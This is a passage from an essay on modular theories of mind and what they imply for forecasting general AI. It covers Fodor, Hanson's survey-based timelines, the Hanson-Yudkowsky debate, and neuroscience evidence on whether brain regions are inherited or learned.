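2. Specialised mental mechanisms should therefore outperform general ones, and natural selection should favour them.
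3. Our ancestors had to solve a great many different problems, such as finding food, choosing mates, raising children and avoiding predators and poisons.
4. The human mind should therefore contain many specialised mechanisms.

The solvability argument is more ambitious, because its conclusion is that a purely general mind could not have survived at all:

1. Any correct account of the mind must describe something that could have behaved well enough to survive and reproduce in ancestral conditions.
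2. A mind has to recognise its errors in order to learn, but what counts as an error differs from one area of life to another. A general mind that learned that sex produces children might pursue it at every opportunity, including with relatives.
3. Some useful facts are impossible to learn in one lifetime. Evolution favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is their degree of relatedness. For a full sibling r is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost, and for a first cousin r is 1/8, so it must be more than eight times the cost. Nobody can learn these ratios by watching what happens after helping a cousin.
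4. A mind with no specialised knowledge has to consider every possibility, and the possibilities multiply too fast. Cuffaro (2008), in *Nativist Models of the Mind*, notes that 32 statements, each true or false, already allow 4,294,967,296 combinations.
5. The mind must therefore contain many specialised mechanisms.

Critics have attacked the assumption that evolution finds the best design. Samuels grants it for the sake of argument but questions whether the specialised solutions have to be mechanisms. They could be bodies of knowledge, all used by one general reasoning mechanism, much as one reader can use books on many subjects. He calls this the library model.

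The library model explains the same facts. A general reasoner could be born knowing that incest is a mistake and roughly how much to help a cousin, and could use that knowledge to decide which possibilities to ignore. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments work against a general mind that starts out knowing nothing, which is much easier to refute. Samuels rejects only the claim that reasoning consists of modules, and leaves open whether vision and language have them.

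The evidence from psychology doesn't decide between the two models either. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in one place, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, a person has to understand that she has a false belief. Many autistic adolescents and adults find such tests hard even when their IQs are in the normal range, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually lowers IQ considerably, routinely pass them. This difference fits equally well with a module that deals with other people's minds and with a special body of knowledge about them, either of which could be damaged in one group and intact in the other. People with Williams syndrome also fail some harder tests of the same ability, and Samuels shows that either account can accommodate this too.

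Carruthers has two further arguments. The first is that a complex mind could evolve only if selection could change its parts separately. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, traces this to Herbert Simon's parable of watchmakers who needed stable subassemblies. But many biological traits don't vary separately. Evolution can't easily change the number of lungs, for example, without disturbing the symmetry of the rest of the body, and the sizes of different brain areas also seem to be linked. The second argument is that a mental process can finish in a reasonable time only if it has access to limited information. But as Samuels later replied, a process can have access to everything and still search only a little of it.

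### Who sorts the inputs?

Fodor thought that a mind could not consist entirely of modules. Cuffaro illustrates the objection with a mind that has one module for thinking about squares and another for triangles. Something has to send each shape to the right module. If a single device does this, it must handle both shapes, so it is less specialised than the modules it serves. If two devices do it, something has to decide what goes to each, which raises the same problem.

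Cuffaro replies that nothing has to decide. If someone throws wooden blocks at a board with holes of different shapes, only the star-shaped blocks go through the star-shaped hole, and the board doesn't have to recognise them. The psychologist Clark Barrett gives a similar answer based on enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecules and react only with those that fit. In the same way, every module could receive every input and respond only to what matches it.

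This works well for squares and triangles, but Cuffaro admits that it is less clear what feature all cases of cheating share. He suggests that a module for cheating could get help from other modules, such as one that infers people's intentions. That makes the job easier, but much of the intelligence may then lie in the sorting.

Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* offers another way to do without a sorter, which he also uses to answer Fodor's claims about global reasoning. He supposes that modules compete for limited mental resources. Someone who wakes to find the street wet will normally infer that it has rained. But if the council washes the street on the first of every month, and today is the first, both facts become more noticeable together. The module that uses them then gets more resources, and the person does not infer that it has rained. The conclusion suits the circumstances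 even though no part of the mind has surveyed everything the person knows. Sperber calls this a vague line of investigation, and says only that Fodor had not ruled it out.

A mind made of specialized modules also has to combine their outputs. Carruthers proposes that language does this. One module might represent an object as being in the corner with the long wall on its left, and another might represent it as being near the red wall. The language system uses grammar to join the two in one sentence, and silent speech then sends the sentence back to the other modules. Carruthers calls this view "moderately" massive modularity because it allows for conscious thought about any subject.

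### Whether to keep the word

David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that evolutionary psychologists should abandon the word "module". They said the two sides of the modularity debate were describing the mind at different levels, so their claims could both be true. Supporters of massive modularity described mechanisms and what they do, and used "module" to mean a specialised mechanism. Fodor and his allies described a person with beliefs and goals, and used the word to mean a process that this central agent can't influence.

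The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a reply by Egeland (2024), who says that most supporters think each module is not just specialised but deals with a particular subject matter. Some opponents reject that claim, so the disagreement is real. Villena also treats the dispute as more than verbal. He considers the general arguments for massive modularity inadequate but would keep the idea as a way of generating hypotheses, since asking what problems our ancestors faced may lead psychologists to abilities they would not otherwise look for.

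Egeland is probably right that the disagreement over modularity is real, but Pietraszewski and Wertz's warning still matters for AI, because evidence that parts of a system are specialised is not evidence that they are encapsulated.

### What each theory would mean for an engineer

If Fodor was right, engineers could make steady progress on vision, speech and other narrow tasks and then get stuck on central cognition, because adding more modules would not solve it. This view is pessimistic, but it does not support a long timetable for general machine intelligence. Someone could find the single missing idea next year or never, and progress on the modules would not indicate which.

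If massive modularity is true, an engineer might have hundreds or thousands of systems to build, but could at least count how many were finished. This version of modularity leads most naturally to the many-modules argument, but it doesn't require each system to have its own design. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers stresses that many modules are systems for learning, and that several may learn in the same way. For instance, a child's system for learning words and the visual system that works out the shapes of objects might both use Bayesian inference, a general method for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

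The library model would shorten the engineer's list further, to one good reasoning mechanism and a supply of knowledge that would not have to be built in. No hunter-gatherer could have worked out from experience how much to help a cousin, but the formula is now in textbooks, where a language model can learn it. The solvability argument is about what one person could learn in one lifetime without books, so it does not show what a machine could learn from the writings of millions of people.

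### Have language models answered Fodor?

If someone lifts a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, a large language model asked where the spoon is will answer that it is still in the cup. It can also explain why a public holiday casts doubt on the story about the bank. Nobody wrote rules about spoons or holidays for it. Fodor thought nobody knew how to mechanise this kind of open-ended use of background knowledge.

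This is partly because these models don't store their knowledge as a list of sentences to check one by one. Most of them use the transformer design, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers representing each word based on other words in the text. In training, the network learns to calculate how relevant each word is to another in a given context. Many models also use all their weights to produce every word, so in a loose sense they apply everything they have learned each time, with a predictable amount of computation.

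Defenders of Fodor can correctly reply that he was targeting the classical theory, and that a network of this kind is not a classical reasoner even though it runs on an ordinary computer. But this makes his conclusion less important for AI. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker had already objected that a mind can be a computer without having the architecture of a Turing machine, the simple step-by-step device Fodor was considering. Some philosophers, including Samuels, have argued that the frame problem also arises for neural networks.

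Researchers have more recently tested abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which Fodor considered central to the problem. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models used facts from their training to make inferences about new data. This is closer to Fodor's challenge than a puzzle that states all the relevant facts, because the model has to supply some of them itself.

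*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues the opposite, that such models only appear to reason in this way. They have learned from human explanations, so their answers have the form of explanations. Given "smoke", a model often produces "fire" because the two words often appear together as cause and effect. The paper compares this to a student who has seen many worked examples and can solve a new problem in the same format. It also cites tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the researchers asked for criticism.

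Those two models are now old, and people accept fallacies too. The comparison with the student is more serious, because a model that could connect only facts people had often connected before would lack the openness Fodor described, in which botany might one day bear on astronomy. But researchers can test whether a model is able to make unfamiliar connections. Whether it also understands them is a separate question, and Fodor's puzzle about relevance does not depend on the answer.

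Sensitivity to a whole system of beliefs is harder to test. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) examines whether models prefer simpler hypotheses, one of the qualities Fodor had in mind. But he meant simplicity judged against everything a person believes, and it is not obvious that a language model has a single system of beliefs, since it may give incompatible answers in different conversations. Its weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, so learning that the bank was closed changes what it says in that conversation but not its lasting knowledge.

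*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turns the frame problem into a written question, which creates a similar difficulty. Whoever writes the question has already chosen which facts to mention, but a robot in a kitchen has no one to do this for it. Long tasks in changing surroundings are a better test because the agent has to notice what has become relevant.

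Fodor's "First Law" was about understanding, and on that point he has been less clearly wrong. Engineers can train a model to draw on a wide range of knowledge, but they can't yet explain in detail how it selects what is relevant in a given case. Fodor wanted an explanation of human thought, and a machine whose workings are obscure doesn't provide one. But anyone who used his theory to argue that general AI was far off also had to assume that engineers must understand general reasoning before they can build a machine that does it. Language models are strong evidence against that assumption.

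## The argument from many modules to a distant date

Few people set out the many-modules argument step by step. It needs at least four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. General intelligence needs many specialised parts.
2. No single method supplies most of those parts.
3. Each part takes substantial separate work.
4. Much of that work remains to be done.
5. General AI is therefore distant.

Premise 1 is about minds. Minsky's theory and massive modularity both support it, provided that what is true of human minds is also true of any equally capable machine. Premises 2 and 3 are about engineering, and premise 4 is about how advanced AI research is at a particular time.

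Either premise 2 or premise 3 can be true without the other. One learning method might produce every part but need a separate, expensive collection of data for each. Or every part might need its own method, but each method might take only an afternoon to write.

John Tooby, one of the main defenders of massive modularity, has also argued for something close to premise 2, that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence. But his argument is based on evolved minds, and an engineer could accept it for animals and still doubt that machines have to be built the same way.

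Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the remaining work is slow. A thousand jobs won't take long if a thousand teams can each finish one in a year. Predicting a date therefore also requires a rate of progress, which the economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate.

### Many tools and small steps

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In *Irreducible Detail* he argues that "the key to smarts is having many not-fully-general tools". He thinks the human brain is smart mainly because it contains many powerful modules and uses many of them for each task, and that ordinary software gets smart in the same way. In his view, the architecture, or overall design that organises the modules, makes some difference, but usually much less than having more and better modules. In *Our Future*, a collection of his blog posts, he says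 a system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules.

He argues partly by analogy with other fields where general theories are of limited use. There doesn't seem to be a general way to break all codes, for example, so codebreakers have to know many details of particular codes and their weaknesses. Finance theory explains a lot about the overall spread of returns but very little about what a given share will do next. The analogy has limits, because codes and markets are unusually resistant to general methods. People design codes to resist analysis, and traders quickly use up any easy way of predicting prices, whereas grammar and the behaviour of falling objects don't become harder to learn because other people have already learned them.

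Hanson also relied on his experience as a researcher. Papers in his field usually included a diagram of the system's architecture and credited it with much of the system's success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that most good systems had seemed to him to be good because people had put a lot of work into them. This was an impression, not a measurement, but he suggested a test in which researchers would vary both architecture and effort and measure how much each one matters. An architecture that adds 10 per cent to performance is worth having but hardly affects when general AI arrives, while one that multiplies performance by 100 could let one team suddenly leap ahead of everyone else. Hanson said that evidence of such large jumps would change his mind, which makes his view unusually easy to test.

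He also warned anyone hoping to find one simple algorithm in the brain. A program with 100,000 lines may spend 90 per cent of its time on 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs at once, those 100 lines would take up about 90 per cent of the volume. A scientist could explain most of the brain's bulk with one simple rule and still know almost nothing about the other 99,900 lines, which the system needs to work.

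Hanson expects AI to improve in small steps because most other things do. Most of the tools people use at work are specific, and he thinks these are worth more in total than the few general ones. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every academic field, including mathematics, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total.

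Hanson used Douglas Engelbart as a cautionary example. In 1968, Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart planned to use each generation of tools to build a better one, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson discussed the case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that effective tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

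A forecaster can be more certain of the date if progress takes many small steps rather than one large one. Suppose the average wait for general AI is 200 years. If everything depends on one discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance is one in 200 each year, or nearly 10 per cent over the next 20 years. Now suppose it depends on 100 discoveries made one after another, each with a random wait of two years on average. The average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only 20, and the chance of finishing within the next 20 years is practically zero. Hanson thought the real situation was closer to the second case. That would make an early surprise less likely, but it is not a reason to put the average at 200 years.

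In the 2019 interview, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. By then he had argued with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go in 2017 without studying human games, and had not changed his view.

### Cyc

Hanson's belief that content matters more than architecture made him sympathetic to Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense by having people write it down. He had earlier built programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. One of them, Eurisko, could revise its own rules and became famous for winning a tournament with unconventional tactics. These programs made promising discoveries at first, but their progress then stalled. Lenat concluded that they had too little knowledge, and that a program with enough everyday knowledge could start to read,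 ask questions and learn for itself.

Collecting this knowledge was harder than listing facts. Lenat (1995) explained that everyday assertions are true only by default and that some are wrong in a setting such as heart surgery, so Cyc had to record the context in which each assertion holds. Lenat nevertheless thought the project was close to being able to support language understanding and machine learning, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

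In "I Heart Cyc", a chapter of the 2008 debate, Hanson defended Lenat's theory as reasonable and admired the size and scope of Cyc's knowledge base. But he noted that Cyc still seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense, which gave little cause for optimism about reaching human-level AI soon. He expected machines to be able to use Cyc's orderly entries well before they could use ordinary human writing.

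Instead, large language models learned from ordinary writing, while Cyc did not become a general AI in 40 years. This is little evidence against Hanson's claim that content matters, since language models also hold an enormous amount of knowledge. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that people have to supply the content piece by piece, which is how premise 3 would apply to common sense. Cyc is good evidence that writing knowledge down by hand is slow, but not evidence of how long other methods would take.

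### The survey of past progress

Hanson based his dates on estimates of past progress. He asked researchers with about 20 years' experience to consider where their subfield stood 20 years earlier, and what fraction of the distance from there to human-level ability it had covered since. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), his own answer for the parts of AI that use probability was 5 to 10 per cent. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed, and none had noticed progress speeding up.

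If 20 years covered a fraction f of the distance, the whole distance takes 20/f years at the same rate. An answer of 10 per cent gives 200 years, and an answer of 5 per cent gives 400. Since 20 of those years had already passed, 180 to 380 remained. Hanson concluded more loosely that it would probably take at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries.

Over the next five years he put the question to other researchers he met at talks and conferences. The table gives some of their answers, with the total time each implies at a constant rate.

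| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years for the whole distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | 100 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 200 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 400 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 2,000 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 2,000 |
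| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 4,000 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the 20 years began | None |

To turn these answers into one date, a forecaster has to decide which subfields general AI needs. If it needs all of them, the slowest sets the date, more than 4,000 years after the starting point. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses the median subfield instead and gets 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5 per cent in 2012 implies the same figure, because 400 years minus the 20 already gone and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce the full range of human skills, in which case the slow subfields would not delay general AI. This is a disagreement about premise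 2, which the survey questions did not cover.

The sample is also weak. Hanson surveyed about 15 people, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving cites "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a group not selected by an objective standard. A larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 asked a similar question. From 107 usable answers, AI Impacts calculated a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure.

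Hanson pointed out that he had limited his sample to people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years gave 24. Perhaps experienced researchers know more about the obstacles, or perhaps most of the progress was recent, so averaging it over 20 years gave a lower speed. Eight people are too few to settle this, and even their median is well under half of Hanson's figure.

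He also had a psychological reason to trust his question over a direct request for a date. He argued that people who think about something in the abstract tend to overlook messy details, while a researcher who looks back over 20 years of work on particular problems remembers what remains unsolved. He noted that people give much later dates for when most workers will lose their jobs than for when computers will be able to do nearly everything. This is a good reason to distrust direct forecasts. But his own question is also partly abstract, because nobody can say that a field has come 5 per cent of the way without some idea of the total distance.

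The constant rate is the most doubtful assumption. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's survey whose answers are known. Even moderate acceleration greatly shortens the estimate. Suppose a field covered 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years, and its speed now doubles every 20 years. It covers another 20 per cent in the next 20 years and 40 per cent in the 20 years after that, and finishes about 48 years from now, compared with 180 at a constant rate. If it had covered only 5 per cent in the first 20 years, it would finish in about 66 years instead of 380. Hanson acknowledged that past progress is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar.

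### Yudkowsky's replies

The 2008 debate was mainly about "foom", a scenario in which one AI project improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. The date of general AI was a side issue, but two of Yudkowsky's arguments are relevant to it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, but drew opposite lessons from this. Yudkowsky noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He inferred that natural selection had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. He thought there might even be a threshold, as when adding the last gear makes a machine far more powerful. He called this only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees have been separate long enough to accumulate many different adaptations.

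The entry *general intelligence* describes what such a threshold might have produced. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers with an instinct for building dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. On this view, people have a central ability to learn subjects they have no instinct for.

In Hanson's account, small improvements in watching, copying, fine movement and speech let humans learn from one another, and culture then accumulated innovations that no individual could have invented alone. The architecture stayed much the same while the content grew. Both accounts fit the anatomy, but neither helps much in estimating how long engineers will need, because the step from chimpanzee to human came after hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution, and engineers have no equivalent of a chimpanzee's brain to start from.

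Yudkowsky's other argument is that AI research will eventually feed back on itself. He compared two ways of using a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, while one who buys more bonds with it earns compound interest. The return y then grows exponentially with time t (dy/dt = my, where m is a constant) instead of linearly (y = mt). So far, human brains have done the research, and they have changed very little in the last ten thousand years. An AI that improved its own design would be improving the researcher, so Yudkowsky did not expect past trends to continue.

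Yudkowsky did not think that feedback guarantees fast progress. Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stopped. A compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, can make itself faster once but gains nothing by repeating the process. He expected an AI that worked on itself either to stall like this or to improve explosively, and thought steady improvement very unlikely. Hanson replied that earlier growth had also opened up new ways to grow, and that the main question was which past cases to compare AI with.

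Yudkowsky's argument gives more reason to doubt Hanson's constant rate than to predict a different date for general AI. Feedback can shorten the later stages of the work, but it begins only once machines are useful at AI research. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought they were nowhere near that, and wrote that when researchers pushed on their designs for general AI, the result was "mainly nothing".

### The toolbox

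A common objection to modular theories is that nobody evolved a module for chemistry, theoretical physics or programming. Our ancestors didn't need these to survive, yet people can learn all three. Critics conclude that the human mind must have a general ability that does not consist of specialised parts.

This is a good argument against a theory with one module for each task, but Hanson's theory is that each task uses many modules. His defenders compare the mind to a toolbox, which has a saw, a drill and a screwdriver but no single tool for building wardrobes. A person builds a wardrobe by using several tools in turn, each for one narrow subtask. A chemist might similarly combine modules for picturing shapes, comparing quantities, tracking causes and understanding sentences. None of these evolved for chemistry, and each is useful for many other things.

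The toolbox also weakens the link between how many things a mind can do and how many parts it needs. Someone with 20 tools could do 1,140 jobs if each job needed a different set of three. A mind with a vast range of abilities might therefore need only a few dozen parts, and each new part would help with many tasks. A missing part would also rule out many tasks, just as losing the screwdriver would make 171 of the 1,140 jobs impossible.

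But separate modules don't produce general intelligence unless something coordinates them. Yudkowsky once asked whether a thousand species with a thousand different abilities would equal a human if they cooperated. Archerfish can shoot down insects with jets of water, and chameleons can move their eyes independently, but it is hard to see how such skills would add up to reading. A defender of the many-modules argument can answer that some modules choose and combine others. The argument is unaffected if these are just a few more modules among thousands. But if they are the hard part, the problem is closer to the one Fodor saw in central cognition, and we can't estimate how long it will take to solve by counting the other modules.

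### A hundred parts and three different dates

The number of parts does little to determine when general AI will arrive, as an invented example shows. Suppose general AI needs exactly 100 parts, and each takes ten years to build on average. Suppose also that the build times are independent and exponentially distributed, so an unfinished part always has an average of ten years to go, however long people have worked on it.

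If one team builds the parts one after another, the average total is 100 × 10, or 1,000 years.

If 100 teams work at the same time, one on each part, general AI arrives when the last team finishes. The average wait for the first success is 10/100 of a year, or about five weeks. The average wait for the next is 10/99 of a year, then 10/98, and so on until one team is left, which needs another ten years on average. The average total is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100) years. The sum in brackets, the 100th harmonic number, is about 5.19, so the average total is about 52 years.

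If one method produces all 100 parts, and finding that method is as hard as building one part was in the other cases, the average is ten years.

| How the parts are built | Average time for 100 parts | Average time for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| All at the same time, by separate teams | About 52 years | About 75 years |
| All by one method | 10 years | 10 years |

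With ten times as many parts, a single team takes ten times as long, separate teams working on one part each take only about 23 more years, and a method that yields every part at once takes no longer. If only ten teams share the 100 parts, and each starts a new part whenever it finishes one, they take about 119 years on average to finish them all.

The example also shows a problem with measuring progress by the share of parts completed. When 100 teams work at the same time, they finish half the parts in about seven years on average. The rest take about another 45 years, 29 of them for the last ten parts, whereas a forecaster extrapolating from the first half would expect them to take seven. Hanson's method could therefore give a date that is too late if research speeds up, or too early if the easiest parts came first.

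The ten-year figure for a single method is as arbitrary as the others. Such a method might be much harder to find than any one part, and could take a century or never be found. Real parts also depend on one another, and some are far harder than others. But even with exactly 100 parts of equal difficulty, the average wait could be ten years, 52 years or 1,000 years, so the number of parts alone does not determine a date.

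## Whether the brain's specialised regions are inherited or learned

The human brain is the only natural example of general intelligence, so both sides appeal to it. Its specialised regions are in roughly the same places in nearly everyone, which looks like evidence that evolution built the mind part by part. But many of those regions may become specialised through experience. If so, an engineer might need to copy only the brain's way of learning.

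### Regions with special jobs

Most of the evidence comes from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Researchers scan people's brains during two tasks that differ in one respect and compare blood flow, which rises where neurons are more active. In *People Thinking about Thinking People*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) compared stories about someone with a false belief to stories about an outdated photograph. In both kinds of story, the belief or photograph no longer matches the world, but an area above and behind the ear responded much more strongly to the stories about beliefs. This area is part of what neuroscientists call the theory-of-mind network.

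The language network, on the left side of most people's brains, responds to sentences whether people hear or read them, but hardly at all to arithmetic. Brain damage can also impair grammar while sparing arithmetic. Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but Numerate*, tested three men whose injuries had left them with very little grammar. They could no longer use word order to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could still do calculations in which order matters, including subtractions and problems with brackets.

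Another network, in the frontal and parietal cortex, is not specialised for one kind of task. The neuroscientist John Duncan named it the multiple-demand network because it becomes more active when almost any task gets harder, whether the task involves numbers, words or locations. Damage to it tends to lower people's scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems. These findings are hard to reconcile with Fodor's expectation that general reasoning would have no particular location in the brain, or with the view that every part of the mind deals with one kind of problem. But scans show only where this activity happens and don't explain how the brain reasons, which was Fodor's puzzle.

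Much of the case for inheritance is that specialised regions appear in similar places in people who have led very different lives, and that monkeys have face areas too. But nearly all babies see faces and hear speech, and signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the same place in each of them. Two general learning systems with the same connections and similar experiences might well develop similar maps.

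### Faces and written words

One way to test whether a specialised region is learned is to remove the relevant experience. *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation* (Arcaro et al., 2017) describes monkeys that grew up without seeing faces because their caretakers wore welding masks. The monkeys did not develop the usual face patches, but did develop patches for other things, such as hands. They may have been born with a rudimentary face system that withered from disuse, but either way, their genes were not enough to give them a working one.

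Nobody could have inherited a brain region for reading, since writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people could not read until recently. Yet literate adults have one, the visual word form area, in nearly the same place on the left side of the brain whatever script they read. *Connectivity Precedes Function in the Development of the Visual Word Form Area* (Saygin et al., 2016) reports scans of children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. A child's brain connections at five predicted where the reading area would be at eight. So a region can form in the same place across people because of early connections, even though the skill is not inherited.

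### Rewired ferrets

In the best-known experiments on this question, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets, whose brains are still immature. They removed some of the areas where fibres from the eye normally end and cut the usual input to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for hearing. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

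In a normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to lines at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit close together. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex*, found both features in the rewired auditory cortex. Individual cells were about as selective as those in visual cortex, but the map of preferred angles was less orderly. The longer connections within the area had changed only partway towards the visual pattern.

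A companion experiment tested whether the animals could see with this cortex. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway*, rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, showing the lights only to the normal side. When they later showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets apparently perceived it as visual, although it reached them through auditory cortex. They could also tell striped patterns apart, but not stripes as fine as a normal ferret can see.

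Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) treats these results as central evidence that the cortex is a general learner. Cannell admits that the rewired cortex works less well than the original, and suggests that crude surgery may be the reason. That is possible, but the auditory cortex may also have inherited features that suit it better to sound. Makin and Krakauer's *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023) objects more broadly that in many famous cases of plasticity, the brain strengthens abilities a region already had rather than giving it a new function. Finding patterns in sound and in light may be similar enough for one kind of circuit to do either.

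The ferret experiments are good evidence that input helps determine what sensory cortex does, but much weaker evidence about language or planning, because nobody has tried to move those functions by surgery.

### Visual cortex in people born blind

Sadato and colleagues (1996) found that reading Braille activates the primary visual cortex of people who have been blind from an early age. In sighted people, this is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Activity alone doesn't show that the area contributes to reading, so Cohen and colleagues (1997), in *Functional Relevance of Cross-Modal Plasticity in Blind Humans*, disrupted it with magnetic pulses. Blind readers made more mistakes and said the dots felt distorted. The same pulses did not affect sighted people identifying raised letters by touch.

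In blind people, visual cortex can take on jobs far from vision. *Language Processing in the Occipital Cortex of Congenitally Blind Adults* (Bedny et al., 2011) found that parts of it respond to the meaning and grammar of sentences. A few blind people can find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned two of them as they listened to recordings of clicks and echoes, and found that the echoes activated visual cortex. Cannell gives this study particular weight because echolocation needs quick, precise coordination between hearing and movement, all of which these people had to learn.

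Other findings suggest that the usual layout partly survives in people born blind. Van den Hurk and colleagues (2017) played sounds associated with faces, bodies, objects and places, such as laughter or clapping, to people blind from birth. Responses in the higher visual areas differed by category, in an arrangement resembling the one that pictures produce in sighted people. These regions may have an inherited bias towards certain categories, whichever sense supplies the information, or they may have inherited only their connections to the areas that deal with people, movement and places.

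The location of language in the brain is also partly flexible and partly constrained. Newport and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Developmental Plasticity after Perinatal Stroke*, studied young people who had lost much of the left side's language areas to a stroke around birth. They grew up with good language, which was handled by the right side of the brain, in the mirror image of its usual position. This may mean that only a few places in the brain are suitable for language.

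### One kind of cortex and a small genome

Under a microscope, most of the cortex looks much the same. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that all of it carries out one basic operation, and that an area is visual or auditory because of what it connects to. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defends a version of this in *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (revised 2026). He concedes that areas differ in the number and thickness of their layers and in the shapes of their cells. But the areas shade into one another gradually. He would expect this if evolution had adjusted the settings of a single method, but not if the areas ran unrelated programs, because two unrelated programs have no useful programs halfway between them.

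If every area runs much the same method, learning is the obvious explanation for why the areas do such different things. The weak point in this argument is the inference that areas work alike because they look alike. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean suggest in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) that the cortex may contain many different basic circuits. Small differences in wiring could matter a great deal yet be almost invisible under a microscope.

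Another argument for learning is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. It has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Cannell estimates that the brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if it described only the brain.

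This rules out a blueprint for every connection, but inherited modules do not require one. Zador (2019) argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning* that genomes hold compact rules for wiring, and that much of what animals do depends on these rules and not on learning. Instructions for a thousand inherited modules, at 10,000 bytes each, would take up ten megabytes, a little over one per cent of the genome. Cannell adds that evolution finds short instructions more easily than long ones, which favours a general learner, but admits that such considerations are hard to quantify.

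### Regions that do many jobs

Some researchers doubt that large brain regions are specialised at all. Michael Anderson (2010), in *Neural Reuse*, reviewed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments on 11 kinds of task, including vision, language, mathematics and emotion. He divided the cortex into 66 regions and found that a typical region was active in nine of the 11 kinds. He concluded that the brain mostly acquires new abilities by combining old circuits in new ways. The philosopher John Zerilli takes the idea further in *The Adaptable Mind* (2020), arguing that what psychologists call the language system is a combination of much smaller units, each doing something basic enough for other systems to use as well.

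The main reply is that a map of 66 regions is very coarse. Each region covers tens of square centimetres, which is large enough to contain several smaller specialised ones. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned people one at a time and examined Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with speech. They found patches that responded to language next to patches that responded to difficult tasks of any kind. Averaging over the whole area would make it look like a single region that did both.

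Both findings can be right at different scales, with some circuits serving many tasks and others only a few. If Anderson is even partly right, the brain resembles the toolbox that Hanson's defenders describe, and it has far fewer parts than people have abilities.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

Cannell uses much of this evidence to compare two theories. In the first, which he calls evolved modularity and associates with Cosmides and Tooby, most of the mind's specialised methods are innate, and learning adjusts them and fills them with data. In the second, universal learning, every important mental method is learned, and a person is born with the machinery for learning and reward, a rough overall architecture and a small library of simple circuits. He compares the brain to hardware and the mind to software that the brain writes for itself.

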